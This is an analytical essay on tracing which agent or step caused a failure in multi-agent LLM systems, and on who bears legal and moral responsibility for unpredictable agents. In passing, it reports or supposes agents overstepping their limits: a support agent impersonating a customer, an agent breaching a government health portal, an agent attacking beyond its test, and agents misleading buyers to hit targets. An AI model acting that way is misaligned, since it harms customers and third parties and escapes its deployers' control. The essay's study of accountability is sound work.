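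Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to find the error in a log. The model either read the whole log before answering, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error. GPT-4o named the correct agent most often when it read the whole log first, with 53.5% accuracy. It named the exact step most often when it read step by step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. All three methods scored close to zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

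The methods were more useful when their results were combined across many logs. In the set of logs from a single system, all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A retailer could use them to learn that its planning agent needs improvement, even if it couldn't trust their result for order A173.

A second test from the same month, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), covers every error in a run instead of assuming that one was decisive. Experts marked 841 errors in 148 runs of research and coding agents, an average of 5.68 per run, ranging from invented facts to failed logins. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% when it had to give both the type and the location of each error.

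### Results in 2026

Newer models do much better, even without special methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Who&When's short runs, which average 9 steps, and its long runs, which average 29. The best step accuracy was 52.4% on short runs and 39.3% on long ones. The percentages for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the study used only 28 long runs. If so, each one moves the score by 3.6 points.

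In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) got the best results on the full benchmark by having a model trace how information moves through a run. The model maps which steps use the output of which earlier steps. It then marks steps that may be wrong, follows each back to its sources and forward to its effects, and chooses the decisive error.

In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in that table, and at step 19 the system answered that two rankings had five films in common when they had six. DeFA identified step 16 as the cause, because the table was right and the comparison was wrong. Order A173 has the same structure, since a correct policy was turned into a wrong plan.

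| Method | Runs tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three methods, GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, short runs | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, long runs | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 (Deng and colleagues) | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
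| DeFA with GLM-5.2 (Deng and colleagues) | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

GLM-5.2 found the right step in only 17.9% of Who&When runs when it read the whole log and answered at once, so most of DeFA's gain came from the method. When Deng and colleagues removed the links between steps but kept the candidate steps and evidence, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, the full method found the right step only 17.2% of the time. Stronger models have come out since these tests, but an agent's run can contain hundreds of tool calls, so accuracy on long runs remains a concern.

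The 80.3% figure is for a different kind of failure. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 runs, according to *CatchBench* (2026), and its makers inserted an error into each one. Inserting the errors makes the labels reliable, but it can also leave traces that make the errors easy to spot.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found such a trace in one part of the benchmark, where the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error. Picking the last step with any reasoning located the error in 99.7% of runs. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. DeFA uses models not trained on the labels, so this shortcut probably doesn't explain its score.

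Inserted errors may still be easier to find than natural ones. On another benchmark, a simple classifier that read each step without the rest of the run found 65.7% of inserted errors and 20.0% of natural ones. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap, but the retailer's result would probably be closer to DeFA's 52.7% than to its 80.3%.

### Recording what crosses each handover

All these methods require inferring from the log how information moved. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes software that directly records each movement of information between an agent's context, its stored history, its memory and the outside world, or from one agent to another. The paper calls these movements state transfers and distinguishes eight kinds, including reading a tool's result, shortening the context, saving a memory, taking an action and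 delegating a task.

Each record contains the time, the component that acted, the person or organisation responsible for it, and the permission it relied on. It also identifies the component's inputs and outputs, and labels each with its source and how far to trust it. When one agent delegates to another, the record adds the task, the permissions the second agent received, and the result it returned.

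For order A173, the record of the handover after step 2 would show that the claim "this order qualifies" came from the planning agent, not the policy document. An ordinary log can lose this distinction. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which software that merges old memories often kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In this way, other agents could end up treating a planning agent's guess as policy a week later.

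The test used 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as an approval that an agent used twice or a summary that dropped one of the user's conditions. With a log of tool calls alone, tracing backwards from the failure found the right step in 16.7% of the faulty runs. A common tracing format gave 10.8%, and the full transfer records gave 98.3%. When the records left out where each piece of content came from, accuracy fell to 48.3%. Most kinds of record took about 12 to 22 microseconds to write, and the average record was 524 bytes.

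The 98.3% can't be compared with DeFA's 52.7%. Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of faults their records are designed to expose, and they acknowledge that the method still needs testing on live agents. The misreading in order A173 is also a different kind of fault, because the policy reached the planning agent intact. Transfer records would narrow the search to the step where correct text went in and a false claim came out, but a person or a model would still have to compare the two.

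### When a changed re-run succeeds by luck

A log can't show what would have happened if a step had been different. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that labels assigned by reading a transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. For example, one well-known study often found inadequate checking in failed runs, but also found it in successful ones.

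Pakhomov and Nijkamp made a similar mistake themselves. They found that 84.9% of successful attacks on agents arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the attack that way, so the finding doesn't show a particular weakness in how agents handle such responses.

Another way to find the step that caused a failure is to change a step and run the agents again. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if the run then succeeds.

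When agents vary from run to run, a single re-run without the error is weak evidence that the changed step caused it. Suppose the three agents wrongly refund order A173 in 60% of re-runs when nobody changes anything. An investigator deletes a polite greeting from the plan, runs the agents once more, and sees no refund. That would happen 40% of the time even if the greeting had no effect. An investigator who tested ten irrelevant steps once each would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.6¹⁰) of mistaking at least one for a cause.

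The investigator therefore needs many runs of each kind, as in the experiment with the note asking staff to be generous. Another way to reduce noise is to keep everything before a decision fixed, change only the context, and compare just that decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) does this because later steps in a full re-run may diverge for unrelated reasons. But a better decision at one step doesn't guarantee a better outcome.

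The unchanged runs must also start from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 situations in which simulated tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed script in place of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved the same way, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the state of the random-number generator. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the fault, and so would checking only the final result, which was the same every time.

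### Locating the decision

Shah handles non-deterministic systems by keeping the steps before a chosen point unchanged, repeatedly rerunning the agents from there, and counting how often the failure recurs.

For order A173, assume that the planning agent misreads the policy in half of its runs and that the refund agent always follows the plan. The table shows how often the refund would recur.

| Agents choose afresh from | If the approval agent approves every call | If it refuses 20% of calls |
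|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (opening the policy) | 50% | 40% |
| Step 2 (misreading it) | 50% | 40% |
| Step 3 (writing the refund call) | 100% | 80% |
| Step 4 (approving it) | 100% | 80% |

Opening the policy at step 1 was not a mistake. Restarting from there halves the refunds in the middle column only because the planning agent gets another chance to read the policy correctly at step 2. Shah's rule is therefore to choose the latest step from which a fresh choice still makes a clear difference, which in the middle column is step 2, where the agent misread the policy.

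In the last column, the responsible step is the approval, because that was the final chance to stop the refund. Who&When would still pick the misreading, since it looks for the earliest decisive mistake. The retailer might want both answers, the misreading to help prevent bad plans and the approval to help catch them.

The method misses mistakes that an agent makes every time. If the planning agent always misreads this policy, letting it choose again changes nothing, so the misreading looks harmless. The investigator then has to insert a correct plan by hand, which Shah's software also allows. So far, Shah has checked the method's accuracy only on small artificial systems with known causes.

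### "But for" and raising the risk

Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" someone's act. Applied to order A173, the test asks whether this particular refund would have gone ahead without the misreading. A different test asks how much a step raises the probability of failure across many runs. The two can rank the same steps in opposite orders, as in these invented figures:

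| Step | Wrong refunds without it | Wrong refunds with it | Added risk | Share of wrong refunds that depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the check on the order number | 1% | 3% | 2 points | At least 67% |
| Describing the customer as loyal | 60% | 90% | 30 points | 33% to 44% |

Skipping the check adds little risk. But when a wrong refund follows, it probably wouldn't have happened if the check had been done, because at most 1 in 3 such refunds would have happened anyway. Describing the customer as loyal adds far more risk, yet most of the wrong refunds that follow would have happened without that description.

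Explaining a single refund requires the "but for" test, but deciding what to fix depends on how much risk a step adds and how often it occurs. A step that adds 30 percentage points to the risk of a wrong refund in ten cases a year causes about 3 wrong refunds, while one that adds 2 points in 10,000 cases causes about 200.

### When only the text survives

Re-running requires a log, which isn't always available. The retailer may have deleted it, or an employee may have pasted the agents' output into an email that doesn't show which agent wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing for such cases.

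Each agent has its own secret key. While the agent writes, the key slightly raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others, in a pattern that also depends on the preceding tokens. A reader wouldn't notice. An auditor who has all the keys can move along the text in windows of 64 tokens, test which key fits each window best, and look for places where the best-fitting key changes.

In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini, using only the text, got 19% to 32% right. A statistical method that compared the text with a typical profile of each agent reached 73% to 77%, and the hidden signal improved on that by roughly 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the setting.

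Identifying which agent wrote a passage doesn't reveal which one caused a failure. When Nian, Cao and colleagues removed all agent names from Who&When transcripts, their system identified the agent at fault only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, compared with 0% to 4.2% without the signal. Accuracy was above 80% for recognising authors, but part of the drop arises because finding the agent at fault is a harder task. Even when the transcripts still had their names, the same small model identified the right agent in only 33% to 54% of cases.

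The method can help only if every agent carried its key when it wrote the text. Replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and translating the text into Chinese and back lowered it by about as much. The method would probably work poorly on a refund call, which is much shorter than 64 tokens and leaves the model little choice of wording. Nian and colleagues add in *Auditable Agents* that the method can't repair an altered record or show whether an action followed the rules.

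### Outcomes that no single agent caused

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose a wrong refund occurs only when the planning agent misreads the policy and the approval agent skips its check, and each mistake happens independently in 30% of runs. Wrong refunds then occur in 9% of runs. If the planning agent always misreads the policy, the rate rises to 30%, and if the approval agent also always skips its check, it rises to 100%.

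Each mistake raises the rate by 70 points (from 30% to 100%) when the other is already present. Those effects add up to 140 points, but the two mistakes together raise the rate by only 91. Shah avoids this double counting with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each mistake's effect over the orders in which the mistakes could be added. The misreading adds 21 points if it comes first (from 9% to 30%) and 70 if it comes second, for an average of 45.5. The skipped check has the same average, so the two shares add up to 91. On an artificial system with the same 91-point total, Shah's software estimated shares of 44 and 45 points.

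The "but for" test has the opposite problem when either of two mistakes would have been enough to cause the outcome. If the planning agent misread the policy and the refund agent also had an outdated copy that allowed the refund, correcting only one mistake wouldn't have stopped the payment, so neither would count as a cause under the test.

A failure can also occur when every agent follows its instructions. The retailer might tell the planning agent to leave policy questions to the approval agent, and tell the approval agent to check only the amount because the planning agent covers policy. Neither agent then checks whether clearance items qualify, and the fault lies in how the retailer divided the work. Who&When's definition would not identify an agent or step here, because it depends on correcting an agent's mistake, and no agent made one.

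*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 multi-agent runs that found that poor coordination and system design did as much harm as errors by individual models.

Harm can also build up through repetition. Suppose the refund agent returns unclear cases to the planning agent, which apologises each time with a £5 voucher, as its rules allow. After twelve rounds the customer has £60 in vouchers for a £40 order. Removing any one voucher would still leave £55, so the investigator would find nothing important by testing single steps and has to examine the loop as a whole.

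Earlier events can have a similar effect on agents that make no unusual choices of their own. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from clean code, but only 36.5% when they inherited code from earlier repairs. In another experiment, researchers replaced the history of a repeated cooperation game with invented records of cooperation, and one model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%.

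*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the steps that several annotators thought contributed to a failure, instead of requiring a single correct answer. Nian and colleagues similarly say that when agents jointly produce an outcome, the auditor has to recover the relevant part of the network of interactions rather than a single chain of command.

Testing such explanations by re-running takes many runs, because the investigator has to change several steps together. A run of 200 steps contains 19,900 pairs, so testing each pair 100 times would take almost two million runs. Shah's software samples combinations up to a fixed limit, which makes the estimates less precise. With transfer records, the investigator could shorten the list using less computation, by skipping steps whose output never reached the agents that paid or approved the refund.

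## Whether unpredictability excuses the people behind an agent

Suppose the planning agent had misread the refund policy the other way, so that a customer with a valid claim for £40 got nothing. The investigator could trace the denial to that misreading and still not know whether anyone should be held responsible. The retailer could say that it tested the agent, gave it the correct policy, and could not have known the agent would go wrong on this order. The model's supplier could say much the same.

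### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, turned this excuse into a general argument about machines that learn:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an event only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines can neither predict nor control some of what those machines do.
3. So, for some of what those machines do, it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.

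Matthias explains that responsibility for an ordinary machine's actions depends on its operating manual. An operator who uses the machine as the manual describes accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something the manual doesn't describe, it has a flaw, and the manufacturer is responsible.

A learning machine can cause harm without fitting either description. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses an important meeting. The operator used the lift properly. The manufacturer built it properly, but the lift has since changed its own settings. Nor is the mistake an ordinary flaw, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. (The argument also assumes that the machine can't be responsible, which few people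 would dispute in the case of a lift.)

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while an agent runs, so the support agent doesn't learn quite the way the lift does. The argument still applies, because nobody wrote the agent's rule for choosing between a refund and an escalation, and nobody can read that rule in the model's parameters. Matthias makes the same point about neural networks in general, which people can test but not inspect.

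The argument is most persuasive when everyone has been careful. Suppose the supplier published the model's known faults, and the retailer ran thousands of tests and set firm limits on payments. The agent then emails the courier posing as a customer, before anyone has heard of an agent doing this, and the courier sends the customer's next parcel to the wrong address. Blaming any of the people involved would seem unfair. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents Matthias's gap as a matter of degree, which grows as people become less able to control what a technology does or to intervene.

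### How much a person has to foresee

Matthias considers in a footnote whether statistical knowledge could be enough, as when a manufacturer knows that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He dismisses this because such knowledge "is not a guarantee against errors".

But people are often responsible for harm that they could foresee only statistically. A driver who speeds past a school every morning can't know on which day a child will step out, but that doesn't excuse the driver. Another of Matthias's examples is a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer may not have foreseen the gallop, but it could have foreseen that a heavy toy that changes the way it moves might hit somebody.

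Under the law of negligence, people who cause harm through a lack of reasonable care are generally liable if that kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the way it happened was not. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole and exploded, and a boy suffered severe burns. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held the Post Office liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

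The result depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals, and the chemicals erupted shortly afterwards and burned a worker. The employer was not liable, because a splash was foreseeable but nobody at the time knew that the cover could cause an eruption. The judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, even though both could cause burns.

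AISI could have foreseen that an agent might attack something outside its test, although it didn't anticipate the specific attack that took place. If someone had been harmed, that general foresight would probably have been enough under the approach in *Hughes*. A court that followed *Doughty* more closely might have required AISI to foresee something more specific, such as an agent deceiving a stranger.

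Statistical knowledge can also show that a precaution was worth taking. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose the support agent handles 100,000 complaints a year and wrongly denies a refund in 2% of them, at an average cost to the customer of £40, for a total of £80,000 a year. If a second check would catch half of these errors, it would prevent £40,000 of harm. If the check cost £10,000, the retailer would look negligent for going without it, even though it couldn't have predicted any individual wrong denial.

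So Matthias's claim about knowledge is too strong for errors a deployer has measured or could have measured. It is more plausible for behaviour of a kind nobody had thought of. Even then, the excuse may not last long. Once one retailer has published an account of its agent impersonating a customer, other retailers will find it much harder to say they couldn't have foreseen it.

### The decision to use an unpredictable agent

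The retailer could not directly control the sentence in which the agent misread the policy, but it did control whether to use an agent, which tools to give it, and whether a human had to approve its decisions. Philosophers reason similarly about drunk drivers, who may be unable to control the car when they crash but could control how much they drank beforehand.

Matthias replies that society can't do without learning machines, because simple programs can't handle tasks such as medical diagnosis or planetary exploration. This defence is weak for a refund agent, because the retailer could have kept its old refund program or let the agent draft decisions without carrying them out.

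The reply is stronger when the alternatives really are worse. Matthias describes a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss as few cancers as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. The clinic controlled the decision to use the system, but that decision was probably a good one, so the clinic may not be to blame if the system wrongly tells a healthy patient that they have cancer.

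Luck also complicates blame. Two retailers might deploy the same agent with the same precautions, and only one retailer's agent might impersonate a customer. If the retailers were careless, they seem equally blameworthy for taking the risk, so it is hard to blame one more than the other for a difference that came from the model's randomness. The choice to deploy therefore gives grounds to blame someone for taking a risk, but it doesn't fully restore blame for the particular outcome, which Matthias thought was missing.

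### Blame, compensation and explanation

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. Unpredictability has very different effects on whether somebody deserves blame, whether somebody has to pay, and whether somebody has to explain what happened.

Unpredictability matters most for blame. An employee who took every reasonable precaution and couldn't have foreseen the agent's email to the courier has a good moral excuse.

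Unpredictability matters much less for compensation, because the law sometimes makes people pay without finding them at fault. Many countries apply this rule, called strict liability, to defective products and dangerous animals. The owner of an escaped tiger can't avoid liability by arguing that tigers are unpredictable, since their unpredictability is a reason for the rule. Matthias wants to avoid the injustice of making people answer for machines they couldn't control, but paying for damage need not imply guilt. If the retailer compensated every customer whose refund the agent wrongly denied, the £80,000 would come to 80p per complaint. The retailer could treat this as a cost of running the agent, and would have a reason to reduce it.

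Unpredictability hardly excuses failing to give an account. The retailer can still say what it knew about the agent's errors, what limits it set, who approved them, and what the agent read and did, even if it cannot explain why the model drew one token and not another.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that autonomous technology creates a responsibility gap at all. Tigard considers responsibility a flexible set of practices that includes asking for reasons, imposing consequences and taking responsibility for things that were not one's fault. These practices can adapt to new technology, and perhaps in some ways include the technology itself. This is convincing about explanations and consequences but less so about blame, because a victim who wants to know whose fault it was may not accept a company's offer to take responsibility as an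 answer.

John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some of them may be welcome. In a tragic choice, every option has a serious moral cost, as when a hospital has two dying patients and one ventilator. Whoever chooses may feel guilty for years, and letting a machine choose would spare them that. This is a reasonable argument for a few terrible decisions, provided the hospital still explains how the machine ranks patients. It doesn't excuse the retailer, because denying a valid refund is simply a mistake.

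### What B2C2's programmer knew

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew when only its software had acted. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and in April 2017 a fault on its side cut the exchange off from outside price data. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program with a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the going rate. The exchange's software was automatically closing some customers' positions, and it bought ether from B2C2 at that price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

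Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because its customers had traded by mistake and B2C2 knew it. No human at B2C2 had been watching the trades, so the court considered what the person who wrote the program knew. According to the law firm WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, Quoine had to show that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and that the programmer acted to take advantage of this. The relevant period ran from the writing of the program until the contract was formed. A majority of the judges rejected Quoine's defence. They found that the programmer did not actually know of a mistake. According to Asia Law Network, they also thought Quoine's own programmer was responsible for setting limits to stop trades at such extreme prices.

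The court's reasoning relied heavily on the software being deterministic. Another law firm's summary, RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, explains that the programmer's knowledge was relevant because an algorithm of this kind generally does only what its programmer told it to do. The court could therefore trace the price back to the person who had typed it in.

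The method requires somebody to have specified the act, whether or not the program is deterministic. If B2C2's program had picked at random from three prices that its programmer had entered, it would have been non-deterministic, but the court could still have asked why one of them was 10 bitcoin. A support agent that runs at temperature zero with controlled arithmetic is deterministic, but the method fails for it, as it does for other language-model agents, because no programmer decided what it would do about order A173.

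Suppose a supplier accidentally lists a £400 coffee machine at £4. The retailer's purchasing agent writes in its reasoning that the price is obviously a typing error, and orders 500 of them. No human at the retailer knew about the error, and no programmer planned for it. If only human knowledge counts, the retailer can keep coffee machines worth £200,000 for £2,000, and would profit from the agent's unpredictability as well as being excused by it. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the consequences of *Quoine*, calls this the "Knowledge Issue", the question of whose state of mind is relevant when no human took part in making the contract.

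A court could use a test that doesn't depend on a state of mind. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge in *Quoine*, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. A court could apply that test to any software, deterministic or not. The agent's log would still be useful because it would show which circumstances the agent had in its context and whether an employee saw the agent's remark before the order went out. If an employee did see it, the case would again involve what a person knew.

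### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia had an easier case. Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot indicated that he could claim the discount after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Moffatt booked at full price to attend his grandmother's funeral, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

The tribunal found that the airline had negligently misled Moffatt. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, it had to establish that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the airline's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made the statement negligently, and that he relied on it and lost money as a result. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", and that Moffatt received $650.88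 in damages.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

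The tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot worked or why it produced a wrong answer. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the airline's policy showed that the answer was wrong. The retailer would be in a similar position if it refused to pay a refund that its support agent had promised in writing.

*Moffatt* is weak authority for harder cases. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. The error was also very foreseeable, since any company that lets a chatbot answer questions about fares can expect some wrong answers. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt with pre-programmed tools. The decision doesn't establish how the law would treat a careful company whose agent did something nobody had imagined.

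### Where the comparison with human agents fails

Companies already answer for unpredictable human agents, meaning people who act on their behalf. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the law on these relationships to AI. In American common law, an agency relationship arises when two people agree that one (the agent) will act on behalf of the other (the principal) and under the principal's control.

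This control doesn't have to be complete. Kolt quotes the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law: "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". Principals have never been able to foresee everything their agents would do, and courts have held them liable anyway. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an English court held a bus company liable for an accident that a driver caused by obstructing a rival's bus, even though the company had forbidden its drivers to do this. By analogy, instructing the support agent not to impersonate customers wouldn't necessarily protect the retailer.

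Kolt finds that several problems with human agents recur with AI. A company has limited information about an agent's abilities before it starts work, and may struggle to judge the work afterwards. Instructions also leave gaps. A user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months hasn't specified whether it may use any website, hire other agents, or mislead buyers. An agent that pursues the profit target may do well on what the user can measure but badly on what they can't, such as honest dealing.

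Kolt argues that the usual ways of managing human agents, incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may fail for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. A sales assistant who wants to keep their job has a reason not to invent a refund policy, but the support agent has no salary or career to lose. A manager can watch one assistant handle six complaints an hour, but not thousands of instances of the agent handling complaints at once.

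The legal comparison also has a more basic problem. Legal agency requires the agent's agreement, which an AI system can't legally give. An employer is vicariously liable when an employee commits a legal wrong in the course of their work, such as driving carelessly. An AI system has no legal duties to breach, so on a strict reading it can't commit the wrong for which the retailer would be liable. The victim can't sue it either. Courts could treat an AI agent's conduct as if an employee had done it, and ask whether it would have been careless in a human. That would be sensible, but it would extend existing law rather than apply it.

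### Proposals in Australia and the UK

Australia began to consider such extensions after an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached a government web portal linked to the country's healthcare system. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the breach did not become public until September. OpenAI apologised, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support a mandatory system for reporting similar incidents.

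On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendations include considering compulsory reports on misaligned behaviour and on cyber incidents caused by agents, and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes the possible offence as a company's failure to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its models.

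An offence like this would avoid much of Matthias's problem. Serious crimes usually require intention, knowledge or recklessness, and OpenAI has said that the breach was unintentional. The new offence would instead depend on what the company did beforehand. UK bribery law has worked in a similar way since 2011. A company can be guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe to win it business, even if its directors didn't know, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

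The Joint Select Committee on AI published the parliamentary inquiry's final report on 24 November. According to Neely's summary, Recommendation 22 is that the law must be able to hold people and companies accountable when AI agents carry out tasks for which those people or companies would otherwise be responsible. This would rule out Air Canada's argument as the tribunal understood it. The summary does not specify whether a company would be liable without fault, or how a court should divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* notes that none of the committee's more than 40 recommendations is law yet.

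The division of liability between developers and deployers has become an issue in the UK. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded in September that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed liability and redress among the gaps in UK regulation of AI.

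Which party can best prevent harm from the support agent depends on the fault. The retailer can correct an outdated refund policy or cap payments, but only the supplier can retrain a model that tends to misread policies. Without records of what the model had in its context, nobody can tell which of these faults led to the denial.

### What records contribute to a claim

Identifiers and logs matter under each kind of liability, but for different reasons. The table is a simplification, since the rules vary between countries.

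| Basis of liability | What the victim has to show | Is unpredictability a defence? | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Sometimes, if nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm | Earlier incidents, test results, warnings, approvals and limits |
| Strict liability for products | A defect in the product caused the damage | Rarely | The system and version involved, and what it did |
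| Vicarious liability | Someone committed a wrong in the course of work for the defendant | Rarely, if the law treats the AI agent like an employee | The agent's identity, on whose behalf it acted, and its permissions |

In a negligence case, the most important records may be those made before the harm. Suppose version 7 of the support agent wrongly denied refunds to three customers in March, and a manager read the reports. When it does the same to a fourth customer in April, the retailer can hardly claim the error was unforeseeable. The customer's lawyer can connect the four cases if each log entry includes the system identifier.

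This gives a company a reason to know less about what its agent does. A retailer that never reviews its agent's logs has fewer warnings for a court to hold against it. But negligence also covers what a reasonable company would have known, and a court may decide that a reasonable company would have reviewed them. Where record-keeping duties apply, they also make it harder for a company to stay ignorant.

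Matthias's excuse is believable only from a company that can prove it took care. A careful retailer can use the same records to show that it tested the agent, investigated the first complaint within a day and added a check.

Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to show that a particular product caused the damage, which can be difficult when several companies supplied parts of the agent. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise, so failing to keep a log could weaken a company's defence. However, the directive mainly covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it wouldn't help a customer who lost £40 and nothing else.

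In a vicarious liability case, records of delegation would show who the agent was working for (the retailer, the courier, or a customer who had brought their own agent) and what it had permission to do. As *Limpus* illustrates, acting outside those permissions doesn't always release the employer from liability.

Causation matters under all three, and unpredictability makes it harder to prove. Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50%. In the earlier experiment with the note asking staff to be generous, at least 71% of the refunds that followed the note depended on it, which would meet the standard. In the invented example of describing a customer as loyal, at most 44% of the wrong refunds depended on the description, which would not be enough. Judges are often wary of deciding one person's case from statistics alone, but an investigator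 who has the log and can re-run the agent can at least give them a figure for the probability of causation.

### The employee who clicked "approve"

More detailed records can also lead people to blame the wrong person. Suppose the retailer requires an employee to approve every decision by the support agent. The log for a wrongly denied refund shows the agent's proposal and the employee's approval four seconds later. The retailer may conclude that the employee was at fault, because the employee was required to check the decision and is the only person named in the log.

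The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little power to control fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

Ojewale and colleagues describe an imaginary case in which a health system gives its clinicians an assistant that drafts notes and follow-up plans. The clinicians are formally responsible for checking the drafts. Some months later, patients with abnormal test results turn out to have received late follow-up. On paper, the clinicians approved every plan, so the reviewers want to know how often they accepted drafts with minimal edits and whether the assistant encouraged them to rely on its default plans.

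The same kind of data could show whether the retailer's employee had any real control. An employee who has to review 600 decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift has 45 seconds for each. That may be enough to compare a purchase date with a 30-day limit, but probably not to read a long complaint and the full policy. If 20 in every 1,000 of the agent's proposals are wrong and the employee refuses only one in 1,000, the approval step catches at most 5% of the errors. If every employee on the team refuses at a similar rate, the most likely explanation is how the retailer designed the job.

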